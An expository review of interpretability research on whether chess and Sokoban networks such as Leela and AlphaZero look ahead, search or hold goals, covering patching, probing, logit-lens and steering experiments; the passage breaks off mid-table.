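The same player's network cannot detect when repetition changes a move's payoff. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but the network's input contains only the current position. A move that throws away a win by repeating the position therefore gets the same high rating as it did the first time. Ruoss and colleagues added code that resets the rating of such a move to 50%, and the player then avoids it if another move has a higher rating. The hand-written step that compares ratings changes the player's choice at once, without any change in the network's predictions. AlphaZero's network does receive earlier positions and repetition counts, so it could in principle learn to adapt by itself.

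The reversed rule from earlier, under which giving checkmate loses, is even harder for such a network to register because it has no input for the rules. The network will keep playing for checkmate. A person who hadn't heard about the change would do the same, and we wouldn't conclude that the person had no goal. This is why the devaluation test lets the rat learn of the change first.

The person would still change plans if told that the rules had changed, whereas the network can't be given that information without changing its input format or its weights. At most, then, the network has a goal tied to the ordinary rules. Its moves fit "it aims at checkmate" and "it aims to win" equally well, and the unannounced rule change can't show which description is correct.

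Mészáros and colleagues came closer to a fair test with Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The input shows that White's king is missing but doesn't include Black's new aim. The network finished last against weakened versions of an engine built for such variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and did somewhat better as Black. However, Black has the familiar pieces and a slight advantage in Horde, and captures are usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could have won some games with the moves it learned there, without adjusting to the new aim.

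A better test would leave the rules alone and change how the network represents the result of a future move, assuming it has such a representation. If its chosen move changed accordingly, the network would be choosing by predicted consequences, and the habit argument would be wrong about it. Millidge allows that amortized training could produce a direct optimizer inside a network, but suspects that a powerful one is difficult to build with a fixed number of layers and no loops. Ruoss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of layers matters. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, one with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles, while those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41%. The extra layers could be computing future moves, or just recognising more complicated patterns on the board.

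## Evidence of look-ahead inside chess networks

To learn whether a chess network computes future moves or only recognises complicated patterns, researchers have to examine its internal activations while it picks a move. Leela's newer networks suit this work well because their structure closely follows the chessboard.

### A list of numbers for every square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studies Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a transformer language model keeps one for each word-piece in a text, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 grid of weights, and each weight sets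 how much one square takes in from another.

After the last layer, the network scores a move using only two of the lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on (the target square). Any information that affects the move's score therefore has to end up on one of these two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares where those moves would happen.

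Leela's network normally takes earlier positions as input along with the current one. The team retrained it slightly to use only the current position, so that they could edit a position without inventing a game that led to it. The retrained network kept its playing strength. They studied it without the tree search. A Lichess account that plays the raw policy of a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, has a rating above 2600.

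### Puzzles that a weak network gets wrong

Look-ahead should be easiest to find in positions where a player needs it, so the team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation of at least three plies. They removed every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network (390,000 parameters) gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10%, since simple pattern recognition might be enough to solve it. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50% and the tiny network predicted the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

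In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check. Black's h7 pawn has to take it, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The first-ply square, where the first ply lands, is g6, and the third-ply square is h4.

Sacrifices like this are very common in the selected puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the first-ply square in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering.

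### Swapping numbers between two positions

The main experiment uses activation patching. For each puzzle, a program tries a few hundred small changes to the position, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It keeps the changes that lower the large network's probability for the winning move to below 10%, then picks the one that least affects the tiny network's output. The altered position should then differ from the original in a way that matters to the tactic but isn't obvious.

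The researchers run the network on both positions. They then rerun it on the original, but after a certain layer they replace one square's list of numbers with the one from the altered position and let the forward pass continue. If the winning move becomes less likely, that square held information the network was using. They measure the drop in the winning move's log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

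Patching the third-ply square after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the square with the largest effect among 61 others in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison excluded the altered square and the first-ply square.

The altered square matters most in the early layers because it is the only difference in the input. The first-ply square matters most in the late layers because the network scores the move at that square. The third-ply square matters most in the middle layers, although the network's design does not require this.

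The square of the opponent's reply doesn't stand out in the same way, even when it differs from the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

### From the third ply back to the first

If the network uses the third ply to choose the first, some component has to carry information from h4, the third-ply square, to g6, the first-ply square. Among attention heads patched one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third-ply square to the first-ply square.

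They then ablated that one weight, meaning they set it to zero to see what changed. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together lowered the log odds much less. Such a large effect from a single weight is remarkable because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass.

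But the single weight matters that much only in a minority of puzzles. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, that weight had less effect than the other 4,095 together. The head seems to deal mainly with pieces that the opponent captures immediately after they move.

The network's 360 heads also include some whose weights follow the way a piece moves, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The team suspected that these heads help work out what a piece could do after reaching the third-ply square. If the third ply was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of that square, except to the square the rook had come from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference. The team used only puzzles whose main line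 continues past the third ply, so that there were consequences left to work out.

A third method, probing, checks whether the activations identify the third ply at all. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. This one takes the first-ply square t₁ and gives every square y a probability of being the third-ply square t₃:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of ( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ )

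h_y is the vector of activations for square y, U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An attention head computes its weights in nearly the same way. On puzzles outside its training set, the probe identified the third-ply square 92% of the time from the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, was right 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

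A probe can find information that a network never uses. Jenner said in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The patching and ablation results show that certain squares matter, but connecting those results to look-ahead takes some interpretation. The two kinds of evidence are much more convincing together.

Jenner also told Filan that the effects are often large but not consistent, and that some of the selected puzzles show no effect. The mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. Jenner guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler cues often determine the move. The experiments do not identify the algorithm. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and find the move that prepares it, or start from each candidate move and work out good follow-ups.

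### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network and followed the lines further. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, numbering the squares in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice on g6 has the code 112, because the first two plies land on one square and the third on another. The heads that matter depend heavily on this code:

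| Code | What happens in the first three plies | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | the opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | the opponent captures the piece, and the player recaptures | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | the opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that moved | none stands out |
| 123 | all three plies land on different squares | none stands out |

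L12H12 also does more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, does more in the rest.

Patching the fifth-ply square lowered the probability of the right first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strongest in lines coded 11223, where the opponent captures on both replies. Cruz collected 2,200 longer puzzles to test the seventh ply and found a small effect. A probe located the seventh-ply square only slightly better in the trained network than in an untrained one, so seven plies is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

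The fifth-ply results also suggest a mechanism that works at more than one point in the line. Head L12H12 responds when the opponent captures a piece and the player then moves elsewhere, whether this happens at the start of the line or two plies later. In puzzles with the code 11223, it carries information mainly from the fifth-ply square. The pattern has exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, but a network that had memorised each combination separately would be unlikely to reuse a head in this way.

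### Two candidate moves at once

All of these puzzles have one clearly best line. To test whether the network also takes account of alternatives, Cruz looked for positions in which it assigns a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, and in which each move leads to a predictable reply and follow-up. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third-ply square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

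A search could produce this result, but so could the simple fact that move probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 45% each and the remaining moves share 10%. If patching lowers the score of one of the two moves by 1 and leaves every other score unchanged, that move falls to 23% and the other rises to 63%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network represents the later moves of both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. Cruz also found that L12H12 handles the two lines independently.

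Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. In a few puzzles where either of two moves begins a forced checkmate, the network's evaluation stayed high when the researchers interfered with one of the moves, but dropped when they interfered with both. A network that rates a position by its best available line, as a search does, would behave this way. The team never found a way to run the test on many puzzles, and didn't publish it.

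Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyzed a newer Leela network called BT4, which also has 15 layers but keeps 1,024 numbers for each square. For each part of each layer, they trained a substitute that approximates the part's output using a large set of features, only 30 of which are active on any square. Many features have a clear meaning. For example, one responds to the opponent's knights, and another to squares that the player's bishop can reach. The team then removed features one by one and recorded how the probability of a move and the activity of other features changed. The features that matter most for a move form what they call its reasoning pathway.

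They retraced the knight sacrifice on g6 with this method. The pathway they found includes features for the pawn that guards g6, a group of features for the rook's attack from h4, and a last-layer feature that carries information from the later attack back to g6. The patching experiments, which used a different method on a different network, found much the same route.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the network's top two moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. It was 1.63% when one move was the clear favourite and 8.39% when neither was. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but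 those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

They call this parallel reasoning. Part of the separation comes from the network's design, which scores each move from its start and end squares. Moves by the same piece share a square and overlap more (13.7%). The results suggest that the network works on several moves side by side and compares them mainly at the end, when it turns scores into probabilities. In AlphaZero's tree search, by contrast, the result of one simulation affects which line the next one explores.

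One of their cases shows how a forward pass can differ from a search. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the team removed White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A tree search that tried the queen move once would get the value of a win from the rules. The network adds up many considerations, and an irrelevant one can outweigh a checkmate. It does take into account whether h7 is defended. When the team copied a feature for squares guarded by Black's rook onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

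### Patterns that span several moves

A commenter on the post that introduced *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* suggested another explanation for the results. The network may have learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can retreat to h6 and block the check. This pattern also depends on whether the rook can use h4, so disturbing the network's activations on h4 would disrupt it even if the network weren't looking ahead.

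The commenter argued that a network that went through the moves and assessed the final position could discover the bishop's retreat even if no training game had contained one, while a network that relied on patterns could not. The commenter proposed removing one tactical theme from the data used to train a network to predict checkmates, but leaving it in the data used to train it to choose moves. A network that looks ahead should still predict checkmates that use that theme.

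Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the trick only for these exact squares, or for their mirror image as well, or for any capture on g6, and so on up to a fully general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads as mechanisms that work in a broad range of positions.

I think the two sides are closer than they sound. A pattern that represents where the rook will land, and uses this to choose the knight move, is a narrow kind of look-ahead, so the two sides really disagree about how widely it applies. Cruz's findings support both sides. The reuse of L12H12 for later plies suggests a fairly general mechanism, but its dependence on captures and checkmates suggests a specialised one. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

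### A test on composed problems

The commenter then tested a Leela network on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and usually have surprising solutions. The test relied on the network's second output, since a player who picks a move because it forces checkmate should also expect to win, while one who picks it by feel may not.

The commenter collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German society for chess composition and kept 1,895 that followed the normal rules and had exactly one winning move. In 1,274 of these, White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves. The network gave the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems.

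It did so more often when the checkmate was further away. People and search programs find longer checkmates harder, so this seems to be evidence against look-ahead. But the commenter also suggested an explanation unrelated to calculation, which is that the composer of a short problem has to make the first move surprising, while a long problem can start with a natural one.

The network's predicted chance of winning is better evidence. It averaged around 40% for the checkmates whose first move the network found, however long they were, and around 30% for the others. It fell to zero when White was far behind in material, even in problems the network had solved. If the network had worked out the win in some of the solved problems and rated those at 100%, and had rated the rest at 30%, an average of 40% would mean that it had worked out about one in seven. The true share is probably lower, because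 the spread of predictions was much the same for solved and unsolved problems.

Jenner answered that the problems were so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, because it looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the tiny network could solve. The commenter had considered the same filter but expected people to object that it selects puzzles networks are bad at. The two disagreed mostly about degree. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the commenter accepted that the results fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and partly on look-ahead.

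Ordinary puzzles show the opposite trend. Lin and colleagues report that BT4 solves 99.6% of Lichess puzzles with checkmate in one move, 89.0% with checkmate in three and 70.7% with checkmate in five. They don't specify whether solving a puzzle means finding the first move or the whole line. If it means the whole line, a network that found each move with a probability of 93% would solve only 70% of the five-move puzzles, even if no move was harder than the others. Neither trend therefore reveals much about how far ahead the network looks.

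Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined Maia-3, which predicts what a human player of a given rating would do. When Litman raised the input rating from 700 to 2500, the attention heads that mattered for forks of the king and queen were deeper in the network, by an average of 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer out of eight. If calculating further ahead took more layers, the shift might be larger for longer checkmates, but Litman found no clear difference between checkmates in one, two and three moves. The study wasn't designed to test look-ahead, so this is only slight evidence against it.

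### Networks that plan without ever having a search

Sokoban, a simpler game, provides better evidence that training can produce planning. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that learns the game from reward alone. It has no tree search or separate model of the game, and it isn't trained on examples from a search. It runs its three layers three times before each step and carries its activations over to the next step.

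Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say a system plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. They studied a network that pushes boxes onto targets, and trained probes to predict from its activations for each square whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the network dropped a short route that proved impossible and formed a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

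They could also replace one plan with another. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's numbers for "never" to squares on the short route, and its numbers for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the network itself took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random numbers of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Jenner told Filan that his team has no such result for Leela. Subtracting what the probe found often damages Leela's play, but so do other disturbances, and the team hasn't steered it to a different move of their choice.

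Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square. Many channels have a direct meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". Of the 96 channels, 59 hold the plan. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

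The weights between the layers extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another path can replace it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher number suppresses the other. After the team multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, which is the sort of generalisation the commenter on Leela wanted to see.

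Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* defined as a trained system that uses internal search to pursue an objective of its own. They treat the numbers along a path as the network's estimate of how good that path is. These estimates differ slightly from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for every step, because the numbers don't get smaller on longer paths. The network usually prefers a short path only because it connects to the target first, and the team exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

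It is debatable whether those numbers count as an objective, but the network does compare alternatives by an internal score, and the weights that start paths at the targets are a plausible location for its goal. The implications for Leela are less clear, because the Sokoban network keeps its plan from one step to the next, while Leela's network must do all its computation in 15 layers and starts over at every move. Leela's network also learned by copying a search, so its look-ahead may have a different origin.

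### What a goal would add

Look-ahead only requires a network to represent a future move and use it to choose the present one. The patching and ablation results are strong evidence that Leela's network does this in difficult tactical positions. Internal search also requires comparing several lines. In the post on *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner explains that a network could look ahead without searching, by following one promising line and falling back on some safe move if that line fails. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines. The work on alternative moves makes this more likely, but its results fit almost as well with the network scoring each move separately.

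Jenner notes that Leela's network could search without representing the goal of winning anywhere, by using many separate rules of thumb about what makes a line good. Jenner also doubts that the network contains a replaceable goal, like the draw score that users can set in Leela's tree search, and adds that the results so far couldn't distinguish a network that tries to win from one that pursues something that usually goes along with winning.

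The patching experiments offer a little evidence about whether the network has a goal. The sacrifice usually fails in the altered positions, so copying their h4 activations into the original position can remove the information that the rook move works, making the sacrifice less likely. The choice of move therefore seems to depend on whether the plan succeeds. But a plan can succeed by giving checkmate, winning a queen or promoting a pawn, and a goal of winning would have to connect all of these.

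A good test would be to look for activations that mark a line as winning, regardless of why it wins, then reverse them and check whether the network starts to avoid lines it used to choose. L12H12 matters more in checkmates and L12H17 in other puzzles, which is weak evidence against a single marker of this kind, although both heads could still feed into a shared marker in a later layer.

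## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

The look-ahead experiments mostly used puzzles that Leela's network solves. In some puzzles it fails, the winning move has the highest probability partway through the forward pass, but the last layers replace it with another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's preferred moves layer by layer in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A much expanded version from November 2026, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines these failures and tests why they happen.

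### What each layer would play

Their method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for the language model GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Normally only the last layer's activations reach the policy head, the final operations that turn activations into move probabilities. The lens sends it an earlier layer's activations instead. This works because each layer adds its results to the numbers it receives, so earlier activations are already in roughly the format the policy head expects.

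Leela's layers also rescale the sum each time, so the team kept the later layers' rescaling steps and zeroed out everything else those layers would add. This method needs no training, unlike other versions of the lens, which train a small translator for each layer to match the final output. That training would tend to hide the disagreements the team wanted to find.

The team had the layers play a tournament against each other, each always choosing its top move. The ratings, which are comparable only within this tournament, rose from 609 after the first layer to 993 after the sixth, then by only about 120 points over the next six. The last three layers brought the rating to 2268. The final layer alone added about 600 points, so it helps a great deal in ordinary play even though it goes wrong in some puzzles.

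The early and middle layers also rank the legal moves in an order only weakly related to the final one. Their top move is the one the network would play if the later layers added nothing, so it is not quite a decision that the network made and then reversed.

### A checkmate that disappears

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by first capturing on f1 with the queen. This move leads after every layer except the last. The value head, which produces the predicted result, rates the position after each move as follows:

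| Black's move | Probability after layer 12 | Probability in the output | Predicted chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 88.3% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 0.2% |

The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so two more follow layer 12. Layer 13 lowers the capture's probability to 30.6%, and the last layer ranks two losing queen retreats above it.

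The team collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles from Lichess, using nearly the same filters as the original look-ahead experiments, except that the correct first move had to be the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. If someone else plays that first move, the network still favours the player's later moves in the line when the game reaches them. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Forgetting is therefore fairly common in hard tactical puzzles, and the team also found it in every other Leela network they checked.

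The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the correct first moves are captures, checks or both. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take two moves.

### Whether look-ahead found the move

Each puzzle has fifteen earlier readings, so some layer might rank the right move first by luck. The team repeated the experiments from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead contributed.

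The results were similar but somewhat weaker. Probes located the third ply in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Replacing the activations on the third-ply square clearly lowered the probability of the right move in 85.9% of the puzzles tested.

The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles that passed this check and still had the right move in the lead after layer 13. The team cut the single attention weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the third-ply square to the first-ply square. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other weight in the head. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

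So look-ahead was necessary for the middle-layer answer in a good share of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, since the information can also travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, simpler cues may have been enough, such as the fact that a capture with check is often good. The finding that look-ahead "operates normally" is well supported for the forgotten puzzles as a group, but it doesn't show that the network found the win through look-ahead in each one.

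### A preference for safe play

Each layer first passes information between squares and then processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer passes information between squares, so the change happens when that layer processes each square separately.

To find out what changes in the late layers, the team used the hand-written evaluation from Stockfish 8, which gives separate scores for things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score on average:

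preference = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, c is the score of a position, and s and s′ are the positions before and after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, the layer's preference for king safety is 11.

Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

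The team then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the other way:

h′ = h + α · n · v

h is the list of activations for a square, v is the direction, n is the average size of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, applied to all 64 squares. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the network normally fails and lost 129 that it normally solves. On the forgotten puzzles, which the team hadn't used to choose the setting, it recovered 71.7%.

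This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover moves the network had already found. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so any push towards aggression should help with them. The team checked whether their safety scores were merely stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect.

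Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence of an override. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers. About three quarters of the improvement came in the last layer, which demoted the move much less often than it did without steering. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the late demotion, not by helping the network find the move.

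The team ran these causal tests on only one network and doesn't know how its weights produce the preference. Stockfish's scores are only a rough guide to what the network represents as safe, especially since the team applied them just one ply ahead.

### What the search would have taught

The policy head learned to copy searches, so its caution might have come from them. To check, the team ran the search from Leela's self-play training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the correct move.

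The positions where the network passes over the winning move most likely never came up in training. Safe play presumably suits most of the positions that did, and the network applies it to positions where a sacrifice wins. The fault therefore lies in how the network generalised from the positions it saw, not in what training rewarded.

A search also corrects most of the mistakes during play. The team ran the full engine with different numbers of nodes, and compared it with a version whose policy came from the penultimate layer. Both versions used the normal value head. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move:

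| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, penultimate-layer policy | Solved puzzles, normal policy | Solved puzzles, penultimate-layer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

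With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the normal version scores 0% on forgotten puzzles and 100% on solved ones by definition. Skipping the last layer would gain about 3,780 forgotten puzzles and lose about 5,500 solved ones. With eight nodes, it would gain about 1,870 and lose only about 330, because even this small search solves most of the puzzles lost at one node. This doesn't make the penultimate layer the better policy for real games, where hard sacrifices are much rarer.

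The search succeeds because the value head rates the position as won once the first move has been played. In the example, the value is almost +1 after the queen capture and about −0.99 after the queen retreats to c8. After trying the capture once, the search strongly favours returning to it. When the training search missed the solution, the value head had usually rated the position after the right move as lost, and the search then directed more visits to other moves.

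### Where the outputs disagree

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy head's top-ranked move, so choosing between just those two moves by value would nearly always give the right one.

But in the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the right move. For solved puzzles, the average is 63.0% even before the move. So both heads miss the win when given the same position, and they disagree only when the value head is given the next one. This weakens the claim that the network has internally solved the puzzle, because it represents the winning line but its estimated chance of winning doesn't reflect that the line wins.

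The forecast fits the policy head's mistakes. Weighting the chance of winning after each legal move by the policy head's probability for that move gives an average of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct forecast of 21.6%. But the value head learned from games played with search, which would usually find these wins, so its forecast is much too low for such games.

The policy head can also be right when the value head is wrong. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on small games whose correct results are known. In noughts and crosses it played perfectly with search, but its value head predicted a loss in some positions where the policy head had picked a winning move. The value errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

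Grupen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training loss, which has no term that makes the policy and value outputs agree. They changed the training so that the program sometimes chose moves by comparing the values one ply ahead, and they added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions on which the value head was inconsistent. This reduced their measure of disagreement by up to 76%. The measure is imperfect because it spreads probability too evenly when it converts values into probabilities. With one winning and one losing move, perfect values give the winning move only 88%, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% still counts as partly misaligned.

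A goal of winning that both heads consulted should keep them more consistent than this, even though training gives them separate tasks.

### Missing goal, poor execution or competing tendencies

The policy network sometimes drops a winning move for a safe one that loses, but this doesn't seem to show that it lacks the goal of winning. In the solved puzzles, the median probability of the right move rises from 47% at the penultimate layer to 80% in the output. Although the last layer makes some winning moves less likely, it makes many others more likely, so its changes mostly help the network win.

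Perhaps the network has the goal but pursues it badly. Steering raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% without changing any weights. If we take 92.4% as the network's capability, and random play scores close to zero, its goal-directedness on Everitt and colleagues' measure is 0.886 / 0.924, or about 0.96.

That is a high score, but it depends on counting the steered network's skill as the network's own. The researchers supplied the push towards aggression and chose its strength using puzzles. Nothing in the network identifies the positions where it should rely on the earlier layers, and relying on them everywhere would make it play much worse.

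The third possibility is that the network has several tendencies, such as looking for forcing lines and avoiding danger, and no single goal that settles conflicts between them. This fits the experiments best, because different tendencies dominate at different depths and researchers can change the move by weakening one of them. However, human players also have habits of attack and defence that serve their wish to win, so competing tendencies don't rule out a common goal. If the balance between them shifts when winning requires it, that would be evidence of such a goal.

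The queen example suggests that it doesn't always shift. Before Black moves, the value head gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing, so a player trying to win would have almost no reason to play safe. The policy head still favors retreating the queen. One puzzle is weak evidence, but researchers could compare positions that are otherwise as similar as possible and check whether the late layers become less cautious as the predicted chance of losing rises. If they don't, the caution is probably a habit rather than a means to winning.

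## What remains when the search is switched off

The forgotten puzzles are a small set of hard tactical positions. Whole games give a broader picture of what the networks can do alone, and several teams have compared a program's results with and without its search. These comparisons measure strength, so they can't show whether a weaker player has lost skill or pursues the goal less consistently.

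### Go, Atari and chess without search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw policy in a tournament with the full system and several earlier Go programs. The raw policy ran a single forward pass per move, while the others had five seconds.

| Player | Elo | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, full system | 5,185 | |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | winning 60–0 online against top professionals |
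| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beating Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beating the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw policy | 3,055 | |

The search adds 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the raw policy would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But the raw policy is only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, a program that ran its own tree search on 176 graphics processors, and would be expected to score 37% against it.

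How the raw policy compares with human players is less clear. In the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, one reply argued that the raw policy can't be far from professional level, since AlphaGo Fan had soundly beaten a professional. Another put AlphaZero without search at the level of an International Master, which is a title in chess, not Go. The rating scale includes AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but the raw policy played only other programs in the tournament, so its rating indicates only indirectly how it would do against people.

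Removing the search hurts MuZero much less in video games than in Go. Across the 57 Atari games, it still played well when the policy network alone chose the actions, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that training had taught the network to "internalise the benefits of search". The word "internalise" is a little strong, because in the Atari game Ms. Pacman MuZero played visibly better with search than without it throughout training. The difference was much larger in Go, where MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move.

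Much of the raw policy's skill also comes from the search used to train it. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser's team trained a network the same size as MuZero's by Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, with no search in training or play. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned to play well even with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the eight actions it had to choose from.

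The strongest recent figures for chess come from *Chessformer*. Its 191-million-parameter network, Leela-CF, learned from games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes per move. *Chessformer* compares Leela-CF with a convolutional network of about the same size that Leela previously used in tournaments. Each network played without a tree search in two ways. In one, it played its policy's top move, and in the other, it rated the position after every legal move and chose the best one.

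| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
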